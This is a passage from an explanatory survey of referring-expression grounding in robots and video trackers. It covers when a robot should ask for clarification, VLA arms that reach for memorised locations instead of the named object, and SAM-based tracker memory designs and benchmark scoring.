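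Researchers have begun training and testing VLMs on absent objects. *Teaching MLLMs to Say No* (2026) rewards a model for answering "None" when nothing matches, and also for giving the reason, such as which attribute doesn't fit. *VIRO* (2026) uses a test in which a system must either locate the object or abstain. *Towards Open-World Referring Expression Comprehension* (2026) introduces a test whose expressions may match no object, one or several, and reports that models with good RefCOCO scores do much worse on it. Training a model to refuse requires reliable examples of absent objects, which are hard to get. When Yu and colleagues used other models to label their training images, they didn't accept an empty result as proof that the object was absent, since the labelling model might have missed it.

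### When to ask

Often the robot has a best guess but isn't sure. Suppose it gives probability p to its best candidate, a wrong fetch costs 10 and a question costs 1. The units could be minutes of the woman's time. If the robot acts on its guess, its expected cost is (1 − p) × 10. If it asks, and the answer settles the matter, the cost is 1. So it should ask when

(1 − p) × 10 > 1, which means p < 0.9.

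Let p be the probability that the robot's best guess is the object meant, and suppose the penalty is 10 for fetching the wrong object and 1 for asking. At p = 0.8, guessing has an expected penalty of 2, so the robot should ask. With three identical cups and no other clue, p is one third and the expected penalty for guessing is nearly 7. The threshold for asking depends only on the ratio of the two penalties. If the penalty for a wrong fetch is 1,000, because the object is a bottle of medicine, the robot should ask whenever p is below 0.999.

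The rule can lead to the wrong choice if p is inaccurate. A robot's probabilities are *calibrated* if they match how often it is right, so that when it assigns 0.8, it is right about 80% of the time. Suppose it assigns 0.95 but is right only 70% of the time. It will never ask, and will lose an average of 3 per fetch when asking would have lost only 1. The opposite error does less harm: a robot that assigns 0.8 when it is right 97% of the time asks unnecessarily, which annoys its owner and loses 1 to avoid an expected loss of 0.3. Miscalibration doesn't affect this decision as long as the stated and true probabilities are on the same side of 0.9.

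A robot's confidence is least reliable in the scenes where it most needs to ask. Qwen2.5-VL-72B was right 92.7% of the time on RefCOCO but only 58.3% on the harder test with similar objects. If a designer sets p from the RefCOCO result, the robot won't ask in either setting, and each guess among similar objects will have an expected loss of about 4.2. Votes from reference photos aren't probabilities either. All five votes may go to the same cup because its lighting matches the photos, even if the cup next to it is an exact duplicate. The designer should measure how often the robot is right in scenes like those where it will work, including scenes with look-alikes. The probabilities also need to allow for the object being absent. If they must add up to 1 across the visible cups, a wrong cup that is the only one in view gets p = 1.

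*CLARA* (2026) reports that VLMs without specific guidance tend to overestimate how well they can ground vague commands, and that asking clarifying questions brought the results closer to what users intended. Its experiments cover visual results, and it leaves moving robots for later work.

Other researchers have looked for signs of ambiguity that don't rely on a model's stated confidence. *CLUE* (2026) uses the model's attention weights, which show which parts of the image it links to which words. The weights concentrate on one apple when only one fits "pick up the apple" and spread out when several do, and a small network learns to recognise the difference. *CLUE* would still need a way to catch a model that concentrates on the wrong apple. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), a VLM scores each possible action from 0 to 1 by how likely it is given the instruction, though these scores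 need calibrating like any others. If the instruction is ambiguous, the robot asks a question that lists the options.

Sometimes the robot can find the answer itself. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (2026) has the robot move to get a better view first and ask only if the user's intention is still unclear. If the woman asked for the cup with her name on the bottom, a look underneath would settle it. If she said only "fetch this cup" and the robot missed her gesture, no amount of looking will help. (When the object is hidden, the robot also has to choose the moment at which to identify it.)

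One way to compare questions is by *information gain*, the expected reduction in uncertainty. With three equally likely cups, "Is it the middle one?" provides about 0.9 bits, while "Left, middle or right?" provides about 1.6, enough to identify the cup. Asking about colour provides nothing if all three are white. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, argue that information gain isn't enough, because people give wrong or uncertain answers to questions they find hard. Their robot chooses what to ask about by weighing how well an attribute separates the candidates against how easily a person can answer, and it keeps asking until one object is left.

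Wrong answers and repeated questions both make asking less worthwhile. If the woman's answer leads to the right cup only 95% of the time, the expected penalty for asking is 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5, and the robot should ask only when p is below 0.85. If it needs two questions, each with a penalty of 1, it gains nothing by asking at p = 0.8, even with perfect answers.

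## Getting the robot to act on the object it was told to use

Suppose the woman has answered the robot's question, and its model has correctly identified the middle cup as the one she means. The arm can still reach for a different one. Training rewards a VLA for copying demonstrated movements, whatever information it uses to do so. If the cup always stood in the same spot during training, the VLA can learn to reach for that spot even when the cup is somewhere else.

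### Reaching for an object that has gone

Many researchers test VLAs on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket". The test tasks are the same as the training tasks, except for tiny changes in the objects' starting positions. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, argue that a model can score over 90% on such a test by memorising movements, so they made bigger changes. When they removed the salad dressing, the arm still went to where it had been and closed its gripper on nothing. When they put alphabet soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup. They also replaced the instruction with "xxx" or random letters, and the arm still fetched the salad dressing with almost the same movement.

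These are single demonstrations, but the success rates show the same pattern. When Zhou and colleagues moved the target more than 0.2 simulator units from its usual position, the models OpenVLA and Pi-0 never succeeded. Pi-0.5 still succeeded sometimes until the shift reached about 0.4 units. On one group of tasks with changed positions, Pi-0.5 succeeded 38% of the time and the other two never did.

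Real robots also fail to act on the object they were told to use. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Pi-0.5 on 100 demonstrations of putting fruit in a basket. When they moved a fruit to a new position, the arm ignored it and grasped at a spot where a distractor had stood during training.

This is an odd kind of misbinding because the goal is attached to a place rather than an object. A kitchen robot with this fault would bring the right cup until someone rearranged the counter.

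### The scene shortcut and the instruction shortcut

An arm that returns to the old place could be responding to the look of the scene or to the words. If each training scene comes with only one request, either predicts the movement. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two in six VLAs, using LIBERO tasks in which the arm picks up a grocery item. They recorded where the gripper first closed and counted a *reach* if it closed on the requested object. This measures the choice of target separately from the skill to finish the task.

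In the first test, the requested object switched places with another object while the instruction stayed the same. Five of the models closed the gripper at the requested object's old location in 796 of 800 episodes, and never on the object itself. Pi-0.5 closed it at the old location in 121 of 200 episodes and on the requested object in 42.

This doesn't reveal which cue the arm followed, because the old place is both where the scene's usual task happens and where the requested object used to be. So in a second test they left every object where it was and asked for a different one. Suppose a robot has learned to fetch milk from the left of the table in one scene and butter from the right in another. Someone then asks for butter in the milk scene, where the butter is at the back. If the arm goes left, it is following the scene; if it goes right, it is following the words, but to where the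 butter was in the other scene; and only if it goes to the back is it going for the butter itself.

The table shows where each model's gripper first closed in this second test.

| Model | Episodes | Scene's usual target | Requested object's old place | Requested object | Elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 167 | 30 | 0 | 3 |
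| Pi-0 | 200 | 0 | 197 | 0 | 3 |
| Pi-0-FAST | 200 | 3 | 191 | 0 | 6 |
| Pi-0.5 | 200 | 36 | 157 | 2 | 5 |

Zhang and colleagues call the first pattern a *scene shortcut*, in which the arm does the scene's usual task despite the new request. The second is an *instruction shortcut*, in which the arm goes to where the named object stood during training. This is easier to mistake for understanding, because the arm goes somewhere else when the words change. But the three Pi models reached the requested object in only 2 of 600 episodes.

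A model can also learn to associate a single word with a direction of movement. In a simulated test from *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models*, the model GR00T N1.6 was told to take either the red or the blue object, with one placed above the other. During training, "red" had been paired with a downward movement. When the experimenters put the red object on top, the model took the correct object in only 5% of trials. It would have scored about 50% if it had ignored the words and guessed, so it had apparently learned that "red" means "move down".

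*Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) also changed the request while keeping the scene fixed. On a real robot, Pi-0.5 went for the original target in 80.8% of trials and for the newly requested object in 10.8%. In simulation the figures were 86.5% and 13.0%. The simulation result is hard to reconcile with the table above, where Pi-0.5 mostly went to a third place. These LIBERO tasks have only two training places between them, which may explain part of the difference. When the original target now stands in the requested object's old place, both shortcuts lead to the same object. But the two places should differ for many of the requests, and the arm went to a third object in almost none of the simulated trials. Which shortcut Pi-0.5 takes may therefore depend on details of the set-up.

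### Whether the model has located the object

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the models represented the new request internally. They trained simple classifiers, called *linear probes*, to read the name of the requested object from a model's internal activity. The probes were highly accurate even though the arm usually reached for a different object. Replacing the whole instruction with a random sentence also cut Pi-0.5's success on the original tasks, from 98.2% to 64.9% in one group and from 98.0% to 11.7% in another. The instruction therefore affects the model's behaviour but seldom determines which object it picks up.

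However, a probe can succeed even if the model has not located the object. A network could carry the word "butter" through all its layers without connecting it to the butter in the image. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked at the attention weights between the object's name and each patch of the camera image. When they moved a wine bottle, the share of Pi-0.5's attention on the bottle's new position rose from 0% to 30%. Across nine moved objects, attention to the object was 6.4 times the image average when the instruction named it, and 1.3 times the average when the instruction named something else. Even so, the arm mostly went back to the object's old position.

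In Pi-0 and Pi-0-FAST, the attention didn't follow the object. All three Pi models started from the same VLM, PaliGemma, which does link names to moved objects. Pi-0 and Pi-0-FAST lost this ability during their general robot training, before fine-tuning on LIBERO, while Pi-0.5 kept it. So the same wrong reach can come from a model that has no usable information about where the object is, or from one that has the information but usually moves as if it didn't.

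### Cutting the connections

Attention weights don't prove that the model uses what it has located. To test this, Zhang and colleagues blocked connections inside Pi-0.5 and watched what happened to the arm. The instruction can influence the movement by two routes:

- In the *grounding pathway*, the part of the network that represents the image reads the instruction, and the part that generates movement then reads the image. The word "butter" can change how the network represents the patches that show butter, and the arm can be guided by those patches.
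- In the *direct pathway*, the part that generates movement reads the instruction itself, without going through the image.

Each condition had 200 episodes with moved objects. With nothing blocked, Pi-0.5 reached the moved object in 29 of them. (The earlier count of 42 also included reaches in two tasks where the object had landed on a spot familiar from other tasks.) Blocking the grounding pathway reduced the 29 reaches to 0. Blocking the direct pathway increased them from 29 to 64 and cut the number of times the gripper closed at the old place from 119 to 61. With both pathways blocked, there were 4 reaches.

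Blocking the grounding pathway changed Pi-0.5's behavior, so the model was using information about where the object was. Its few correct reaches evidently depended on that pathway, while the direct pathway was pulling the arm back to the old place.

In unchanged scenes, Pi-0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct pathway blocked. The shortcut was almost redundant there, which helps explain how it survived training. In every demonstration the object was at its usual place, so both pathways led to the same spot and nothing penalised the direct one. (Counterfactual training data, in which the two lead to different places, is one remedy.)

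Zhang and colleagues also fed different instructions into the two pathways. In one task where the orange juice had been moved, the image part received the orange juice instruction while the movement part received an instruction for another object. The gripper closed at that other object's old location in 16 of 50 episodes. It never did so when the movement part got the orange juice instruction or no instruction. The direct pathway seems to store something like a location for each object.

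Even with the direct pathway blocked, the robot failed to reach most of the moved objects. By the strict count, Pi-0 reached none with either cut, as expected of a model whose attention no longer follows the named object.

### Steering the arm towards the object

The two pathways conflict, so Zhang and colleagues strengthened one and weakened the other while the robot was running. Their method, *Pathway-Separated Guidance*, relies on how Pi-0.5 generates movements. The model starts from random numbers and adjusts them in small steps until they form a short sequence of arm movements. At each step it predicts a velocity v, which gives the direction and size of the next adjustment.

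The method calculates this velocity three times: once normally, once with the main camera's image patches unable to read the object names, and once with the movement part unable to read the instruction. Subtraction then gives the effect of each pathway:

v_g = v − v(image cannot read the names)

v_d = v − v(movement cannot read the instruction)

The model then uses a corrected velocity in place of v:

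v + a·v_g − b·v_d

The first term is the model's ordinary prediction. The second, a·v_g, increases the grounding pathway's contribution, and Zhang and colleagues set a to 5. The third, −b·v_d, subtracts the direct pathway's contribution, removing it completely when b is 1.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the arm moves along one line, with the butter in the positive direction and its old place in the negative direction. The ordinary velocity is −0.4, so the arm is heading for the old place. Without the names in the image, the velocity would be −0.5, so v_g is +0.1, a weak pull towards the butter. Without the direct pathway, the velocity would be +0.1, so v_d is −0.5, a strong pull away from the butter. The corrected velocity is −0.4 + 5 × 0.1 + 0.5 = +0.6, so the arm turns towards the butter.

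Nobody has to give the program the butter's coordinates or retrain the model. But each new batch of movements takes about 0.25 seconds to compute instead of about 0.16.

In 500 simulated episodes with moved grocery items, the method raised the share in which Pi-0.5 reached for the requested object from 22.0% to 52.6%, and raised task success from 16.6% to 40.8%. The unmodified model never reached the moved milk in 50 attempts, while the corrected model reached it in 46. Success on the original LIBERO tasks fell from 96.7% to 95.2%. The gain was smaller when the request changed instead of the layout. Across three groups of these tasks, the share of episodes in which the model reached for the requested object rose from 44.6% to 50.4%.

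Zhang and colleagues chose a and b partly by trying them on some of the same tasks and starting positions. On episodes that shared neither, reaches rose from 18.2% to 42.5% and success from 13.9% to 28.2%. These improvements are still large, and the results are better estimates of how the method would perform on new tasks.

Both corrections help. In a smaller comparison of 200 episodes, the unmodified model made 42 reaches. Removing the direct effect alone gave 75, strengthening the grounding effect alone gave 89, and doing both gave 105. An older method, CAG, strengthens the influence of the whole instruction at once, so it can also strengthen the shortcut that sends the robot to the wrong place. With CAG, Pi-0.5's reaches for the moved alphabet soup fell from 21 to 5 out of 50.

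This kind of guidance can only amplify a link the model already has. Pi-0.5's attention showed little preference for the barbecue sauce when the instruction named it, and in the main test the method added no reaches for that object. On Pi-0 it produced 6 reaches in 500 episodes. Distance was another problem. For objects moved more than 30 cm, the method raised reaches from 24% to 50%, but success only from 6% to 13%. When Zhang and colleagues replaced v_g with a push in the object's true direction, reaches rose to 81% but success to only 18%. Even an arm that goes to the right object often can't complete the task from an unfamiliar position. All of these tests were in simulation.

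### Scenes in which the words matter

An ordinary LIBERO scene gives its task away, so a high score says little about whether the robot used the instruction. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InstructMove*, built a simulated test in which the picture alone is never enough. Let G be the set of goals the robot could plausibly carry out in a scene, and g* the one it was asked to carry out. Every scene must satisfy

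|G| ≥ 2, with g* in G, and only g* matching the instruction.

In every task, the robot could pick up at least two objects, or put one down in at least two places, and only the instruction determines which is right. In the category tasks, the target stands among five objects of other kinds. In the attribute tasks, it stands beside two objects of its own kind that differ from it in something like colour or size. The spatial tasks have two objects of the same kind, and the instruction refers to one by its position, such as "left of" a third object. In a fourth group, the robot has to choose both an object and a destination.

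Zhao and colleagues score reaching and lifting separately. For tasks that only involve picking something up, the score is

S = 0.5 × Reach + 0.5 × Lift

where Reach is 1 if the gripper comes close enough to the correct object, and Lift is 1 if it raises that object. A robot that reaches the right mug and drops it gets 0.5. A robot that lifts the wrong mug perfectly gets nothing for the lift.

They fine-tuned four models on 100 demonstrations per task and tested each on 100 new scenes per task. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which each model reached the correct object, followed by the percentage in which it lifted that object.

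| Model | Category (six objects) | Attribute (three objects) | Spatial (two candidates) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pi-0 | 34 / 4 | 44 / 5 | 36 / 2 |
| Pi-0.5 | 82 / 57 | 81 / 62 | 46 / 15 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 76 / 17 | 76 / 7 | 50 / 1 |
| Motus | 41 / 10 | 69 / 17 | 51 / 2 |

GR00T N1.7 usually reaches the correct object in the first two kinds of task but rarely gets it off the table, so it mostly needs better grasping. The spatial tasks are a different matter. With two candidates, a robot that always went to one of them at random would reach the correct one about half the time, and no model did noticeably better. (Those tasks used a different robot arm, so the lifting rates aren't directly comparable with the other columns.)

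Pi-0.5 failed to reach the correct object in 18 of the category scenes. In most of these it lifted something else, and 15 of the objects it lifted shared an obvious feature with the target, such as colour or shape. When asked for a yellow lemon, it went for a yellow lotion bottle, and when asked for a stubby pencil sharpener, it went for a cube-shaped object. The instruction had some influence in these cases, but the arm followed one striking word or feature rather than the whole description. This error would have gone unnoticed if the lemon had been the only yellow object in the scene.

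When Zhao and colleagues changed the request in 100 fixed scenes, Pi-0.5 reached the new target 72% of the time, compared with 74% for the original request. Jiang and colleagues found 13.0% in a similar test. The tasks and robots differ, but the difference in training probably matters most. Zhao and colleagues had fine-tuned the model on scenes full of plausible alternatives, where following the words was the only reliable way to succeed. The model still usually lifted something when the instruction was empty or named an object that wasn't there.

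The training also carried over to a real robot. In 50 trials with at least five similar distractors each, Pi-0.5 trained on 200 real demonstrations reached the correct object 19 times and lifted it 11 times. With 2,000 simulated demonstrations added, it reached the correct object 34 times and lifted it 18 times.

InstructMove can't test the example of the father's cup, in which pointing singles out one of three matching cups, because its scenes require a description that fits only one object.

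### When the supervisor chooses the wrong bowl

Another approach is to have a separate program choose the object, as Vo and colleagues also did. *FIT-MAC* (Li, Dang and colleagues, 2026) puts a supervising system around an unmodified VLA. A planner extracts the target and any spatial relation from the instruction. A detector finds candidate objects, and a VLM chooses among them if the match is unclear. The system locks on to the chosen object. While the VLA moves the arm, a verifier checks whether the lock still looks right and whether the arm is making progress. If the lock seems wrong, the system chooses the target again. If the arm stalls, a simple controller takes over and moves the gripper to the locked object.

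With OpenVLA as the underlying model, this raised the success rate from 0% to 93.4% with moved grocery items and from 0% to 87.2% with changed requests. Success rose less in tasks where the robot has to tell bowls apart by their position, from 0% to 40.2% with moved objects and to 37.8% with changed requests.

Most of the improvement with moved grocery items came from the controller. When Li and colleagues removed it, success fell from 94% to 4%, although the rest of the system could still identify the object and rewrite the instruction for OpenVLA. A clearer instruction apparently did little to change where the arm went.

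A controller that reliably goes to the locked object will also go there when the lock is wrong. In one episode, the instruction was to pick up the bowl next to the cookie box and put it on the plate. The detector found the candidate bowls, but the VLM chose the one next to the ramekin, and the controller grasped that one. Better grasping would not have helped. The verifier's progress measure can't catch this kind of error either, because it tracks the distance between the gripper and the *locked* object, so it registers progress as the gripper approaches the wrong bowl. Only the separate check on the lock could have revealed the mistake.

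This may be why the controller sometimes lowered the success rate. With Pi-0.5 as the underlying model, success on the bowl tasks with changed requests was 25% with the controller and 47% without it. If the VLM often picks the wrong bowl, the robot may do better when the VLA can go somewhere else.

When several objects fit the instruction, FIT-MAC also favours the one nearest the gripper. If the woman says "fetch the white cup" and all three cups fit, the controller would very reliably fetch the nearest cup, even if she meant another.

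## Keeping track of the object from frame to frame

A robot that has identified the right object can still start tracking a different one on the way to it. If the object is a cup on a counter, the robot has to track it for a few seconds. A self-driving taxi told to "follow that car" may have to track the car for half an hour, at 30 frames a second, in traffic full of similar cars.

### The tracking loop

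The simplest trackers start with a *template*, a picture of the target cut out of the first frame. They then repeat three steps for every new frame:

1. Take a region of the new frame around the target's last known position.
2. Compare the template with each part of that region, and put a box around the best match.
3. Update the template with what is now inside the box, or leave it as it was.

Searching only a small region works because a car moves very little in a thirtieth of a second. It also excludes look-alikes elsewhere in the picture. But if the car disappears behind a lorry and comes out beyond the edge of the region, the tracker won't find it. Some part of the region is always the best match, even when the car isn't there, so the tracker needs a measure of confidence to determine when to report nothing.

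### Whether to update the template

If the tracker never updates its template, later mistakes cannot corrupt the template, but the car's appearance can change until it no longer matches. A picture of the car's rear in daylight is a poor match for its side under orange street lights. Updating the template can let the tracker keep up with these changes, but the tracker's mistakes also become part of the template.

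Suppose each frame replaces 10% of the template with C, the contents of the current box:

T_new = 0.9 × T_old + 0.1 × C

Now a van pulls in front of the car, and the box stays where it was, so it contains only the van. After seven frames, the van makes up more than half of the template. After ten frames, or a third of a second, the original picture makes up 0.9¹⁰ of the template, about 35%, and after a full second only about 4%.

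A slower update doesn't solve the problem, because the formula treats a change in the car's appearance the same way as a van in front of the car. At 1% per frame, about 90% of the original template survives the same ten frames. But when the car drives into a tunnel and looks different, the template needs 69 frames, more than two seconds, to take in half of the change.

Drift can also start when the van covers only part of the car, as with the silver car at dusk. If the van's edge filled 20% of the box and the box did not move, the template would never become more than 20% van. Drift gets worse because the box does move, and a template that includes some of the van may match best slightly closer to the van.

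One compromise is to keep two templates, or pictures of the object. *VOS-Agent* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a tracker called SUTrack, which keeps the original picture throughout and updates the second only when its confidence in the match is high. The original limits how far the tracker drifts from the object, but it helps less once the object no longer looks much like that picture.

### How SAM 2 stores past frames

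Many recent trackers store several whole frames instead of blending everything into one template. SAM 2 has seven memory slots. The first permanently holds the opening frame with the user's mask. The other six hold the most recent frames, each with the mask SAM 2 produced for it, and every new frame replaces the oldest of the six (*first in, first out*). At 30 frames a second, those six slots cover a fifth of a second.

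To find the target in a new frame, SAM 2 compares the frame's features with those in all seven slots. It then proposes three masks and predicts each one's *intersection over union* (IoU) with the target, which is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. An IoU of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no overlap. SAM 2 outputs the mask with the highest predicted IoU and stores it.

Suppose that in frame 100 the highest-scoring mask covers the van. SAM 2 stores the frame with the van marked as the target, so in frame 101 five recent memories mark the car and one marks the van. If the van is chosen again, the next frame has four memories of the car and two of the van. If this continues, by frame 106 all six recent memories mark the van, and only the opening frame still marks the car. *Rethinking Memory Design in SAM-Based Visual Object Tracking* (Alansari, Naseer and colleagues,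 2025) describes how this reinforcement builds up into a change of identity. A single bad mask makes another more likely, but it does no lasting damage if the next masks are right, because it drops out of memory after six frames.

SAM 2 also stores frames in which it found no target, so if a lorry hides the car for six frames, no recent view of the car is left in memory. Videnović, Kristan and Lukežič (2025), in *Distractor-Aware Memory-Based Visual Object Tracking*, show this happening with a bus. SAM 2.1, a retrained version of SAM 2, followed the bus until something hid it completely, and didn't find it when it reappeared.

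### DAM4SAM: a separate memory for distractors

Videnović and colleagues noticed that shortly before SAM 2 switches to a distractor, one of its two rejected masks often covers that distractor already. Their tracker, DAM4SAM, uses this as a warning. It keeps SAM 2's network unchanged and divides the memory into two parts.

The *recent-appearance memory* has three slots and stores what the target looks like now. It always includes the latest frame, but otherwise takes only every fifth frame, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. It skips frames with an empty mask.

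The *distractor-resolving memory* holds the opening frame and up to three others in which the tracker had the right target while a distractor was nearby. These frames show the distractor as background, which helps SAM 2 to tell it from the target later. DAM4SAM admits a frame to this memory only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The mask isn't empty, and at least five frames have passed since the last addition.
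- A rejected mask extends well beyond the chosen one. To check this, the program draws one box around the chosen mask and another around the chosen mask together with the largest connected piece of the rejected mask. The first box must have less than 70% of the area of the second.
- The predicted IoU of the chosen mask is above 0.8.
- The area of the chosen mask is within 20% of its median over the last ten frames.

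Suppose the box around the car measures 100 by 60 pixels. If a rejected mask also covers the van alongside, the larger box might measure 220 by 60. The ratio is then 0.45, so the program flags a possible distractor. If the rejected mask only adds a wing mirror, the ratio is about 0.95 and the program flags nothing.

Existing test videos were too easy to show whether this helped, so Videnović and colleagues built a harder set called DiDi. They started with 808 videos from older tests and used an image network to find regions that resembled the target. A frame counted as containing distractors if the similar-looking area outside the target was more than half the size of the similar-looking area inside it. They kept the 180 videos in which at least a third of the frames contained distractors. These videos average about 1,500 frames.

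They added the changes to SAM 2.1 one at a time. In the table, *robustness* is the share of frames in which the tracker follows the target, and *quality* is an overall score out of 100.

| Version | Quality | Robustness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAM 2.1 | 64.9 | 88.7% |
| Skips frames with an empty mask | 66.5 | 90.3% |
| Also stores only every fifth frame | 66.7 | 91.4% |
| Also has a distractor memory, filled whenever tracking is stable | 67.2 | 93.2% |
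| The same, but filled whenever a distractor seems to be present | 64.4 | 91.3% |
| The same, but filled only when both are true (DAM4SAM) | 69.4 | 94.4% |

DAM4SAM roughly halved the share of frames in which tracking failed, from 11.3% to 5.6%. The fifth row shows that a memory meant to prevent errors can easily add to them. A rejected mask may differ from the chosen one because a distractor is nearby or because the chosen mask is wrong. In the second case, the program stores the wrong mask as a reference.

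With the new memory rules, a small network tracked objects nearly as well as a much larger one without them. The smallest version of DAM4SAM, with 39 million parameters, scored 64.2, while the largest SAM 2.1, with 224 million, scored 64.9. DAM4SAM still fails in some extreme cases. In one video it followed a white rabbit in front of an avalanche for almost half the sequence before losing it against the snow.

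The stability checks can fail because they rely on SAM 2's own predictions. If the tracker has already switched from the car to the van and produces steady, confident masks of the van, a frame can pass every check with the van marked as the target and the car as background. The distractor memory then makes it harder for the tracker to return to the car.

### SENTRY: checking a mask before storing it

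A confident mask can still be on the wrong object, so Alansari, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *SENTRY*, check where the object in the mask has been. SENTRY is an add-on for SAM 2 and trackers based on it, including DAM4SAM. Before the tracker stores anything, SENTRY collects several candidate masks and follows each one *backwards* through the last ten frames. It then compares each candidate's path with the target's recorded path by averaging the IoU of their boxes:

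similarity = (IoU in frame t−1 + … + IoU in frame t−10) / 10

Suppose one candidate mask covers the tracked car and another covers a van that has just overlapped it. Ten frames ago the van was in the next lane, so its path barely overlaps the car's, and SENTRY stores the car's mask. SENTRY also keeps the paths of rejected candidates for a while and uses them to rule out masks that move like a known distractor. If no candidate fits, it predicts the target's position from its recent motion.

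The students in Pylyshyn and Storm's experiment also had only each object's path to identify it by. But SENTRY's recorded path consists of masks that the tracker chose earlier. Once the tracker has followed the van for ten frames, the whole recorded path is the van's, so the check favours the van. A longer record didn't help in tests on one set of long videos, where the score peaked with a record of ten frames and was a point lower with thirty.

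SENTRY's gains are consistent but small. It raised DAM4SAM's quality on DiDi from 69.4 to 70.5 and its robustness from 94.4% to 95.6%. It slowed the large SAM 2 from 44 frames a second to about 33, which is still fast enough for ordinary video. In one test, a tiny target left the view for about 100 frames, and none of the trackers that Alansari and colleagues tried found it again.

### SAM 3 and the VOTS challenges

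SAM 3, the successor to SAM 2, has a stronger network and stores a frame only when it computes a high confidence that the target is present. In the 2025 comparison, Alansari and colleagues rebuilt several SAM 2 memory designs on top of SAM 3 to see whether they still helped. SAMURAI gives more weight to masks that fit the target's predicted motion. HiM2SAM does something similar with a rough motion estimate and adds a finer one when confidence is low. The table lists quality, then robustness, on DiDi and VOTS2024, a test of 144 videos from the best-known yearly tracking competition.

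| Memory design | SAM 2, DiDi | SAM 2, VOTS2024 | SAM 3, DiDi | SAM 3, VOTS2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model's own | 64.7 / 87.7% | 66.1 / 79.0% | 70.9 / 94.5% | 72.7 / 87.5% |
| SAMURAI | 67.0 / 92.3% | 67.3 / 85.1% | 71.4 / 95.6% | 71.6 / 89.5% |
| HiM2SAM | 67.0 / 91.9% | 66.2 / 84.2% | 71.1 / 94.9% | 69.9 / 88.7% |
| DAM4SAM | 69.4 / 94.4% | 71.1 / 86.4% | 72.1 / 96.0% | 73.0 / 89.9% |

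SAM 3 with its own memory does better than SAM 2 with any of the added designs. DAM4SAM's memory still helps SAM 3, but it raises quality on DiDi by only 1.2 points, compared with 4.7 for SAM 2. On VOTS2024, the other two designs raise SAM 3's robustness but lower its quality, possibly because they more often mark a target when none is in view. Engineers wrote all of these rules by hand, but a program can also learn what to store by trial and error.

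S3-Track, the more complex system that won the 2024 competition, scored 72.2 on the same videos, so SAM 3 now beats it without any added memory design. The competition has since broadened. *Visual object tracking and segmentation challenge workshop* (Kristan, Matas and colleagues) reports that the 2025 edition covered 32 trackers in three sub-challenges: whole objects, objects that change their topology, and real-time tracking. For 2026, the organisers announced harder videos and a new challenge in which the tracker gets a description of its target.

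### What MOSEv2 shows is still hard

The problem remains unsolved, despite robustness of 96% on DiDi. MOSEv2 is a much harder collection, with 5,024 videos and 10,074 labelled objects. Ding, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *MOSEv2*, included crowds, fog, night scenes, camouflage and objects that keep disappearing, such as a vehicle that passes under one bridge after another. Yan, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Label Enhanced Cascaded Framework*, report that 61.8% of MOSEv2's targets disappear at some point and 50.3% reappear. Each target has 13.6 similar distractors on average, and about half of the targets cover less than 1% of the picture. SAM 2 scores 90.7 on DAVIS 2017, an older test with clearly visible objects, but 50.9 on MOSEv2.

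The best MOSEv2 challenge result is Wu and colleagues' 69.8, from August 2026. They run SAM 3 on every video and add a second model for two kinds of target. For tiny objects, they also run SUTrack, which corrects SAM 3 when their outputs differ and SUTrack's confidence is high. For objects with a feature that can be described in words, such as a logo or a playing card, a VLM writes a description and uses it to search each frame for the object. If the VLM and SAM 3 select different objects, the VLM compares both with the original picture. A description can't distinguish between objects that look identical.

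The runner-up, *Competitive Memory Readout for Robust Video Object Segmentation* (2026), compares SAM 3's memory of the target with evidence for similar objects of the same class. The challenge also gives trackers separate scores for stretches where the target disappears and stretches where it comes back.

| System, August 2026 | Overall | Disappearance | Reappearance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAM 3 alone | 62.5 | 78.9 | 25.3 |
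| *Competitive Memory Readout* | 66.2 | 81.6 | 26.9 |
| *VOS-Agent* | 69.8 | 79.1 | 34.9 |

All three are fairly good at reporting that the target has gone, but bad at finding it again. Improving one can make the other worse. In a comparison in *LSVOS 2025 Challenge Report* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2025), DAM4SAM's memory raised SAM 2's reappearance score from 27.1 to 34.2 but lowered its disappearance score from 64.5 to 57.2. A tracker that more readily accepts a returning car as its target is probably also more likely to accept a different car.

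Scores from different challenges don't measure progress well. In October 2025 the winner scored 39.9. In April 2026 the *VOS-Agent* team won with 56.9, using much the same method. *Advancing Complex Video Object Segmentation via Tracking-Enhanced Prompt* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes that method. The team's score rose by 13 points between April and August, but the score for SAM 3 alone rose by 16, from 46.6 to 62.5, so the August test was probably easier. SAM 3's reappearance score fell over the same period, from 31.5 to 25.3.

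The scoring rule has a flaw of its own. If the target is absent from a frame, a tracker that outputs nothing gets full marks for that frame. Hong, Park and colleagues (2026), in *When Predicting Nothing Beats SAM 3*, break the standard score down as follows:

score = τ × p₁ × s + (1 − τ) × p₀

Here τ is the share of frames in which the target is visible, p₁ is how often the tracker outputs a mask in those frames, s is how good those masks are, and p₀ is how often it correctly outputs nothing when the target is absent. Hong and colleagues collected videos in which the target is visible only about 20% of the time. On these videos, SAM 3 scores 0.2 × 0.89 × 0.84 + 0.8 × 0.80 ≈ 0.79, of which 0.64 comes from frames without a target. A program that never outputs a mask scores 0.80. Hong and colleagues propose instead a scoring rule that compares the masks over the whole video at once. Under that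 rule, the program that never outputs a mask scores 0 and SAM 3 scores 56 out of 100.

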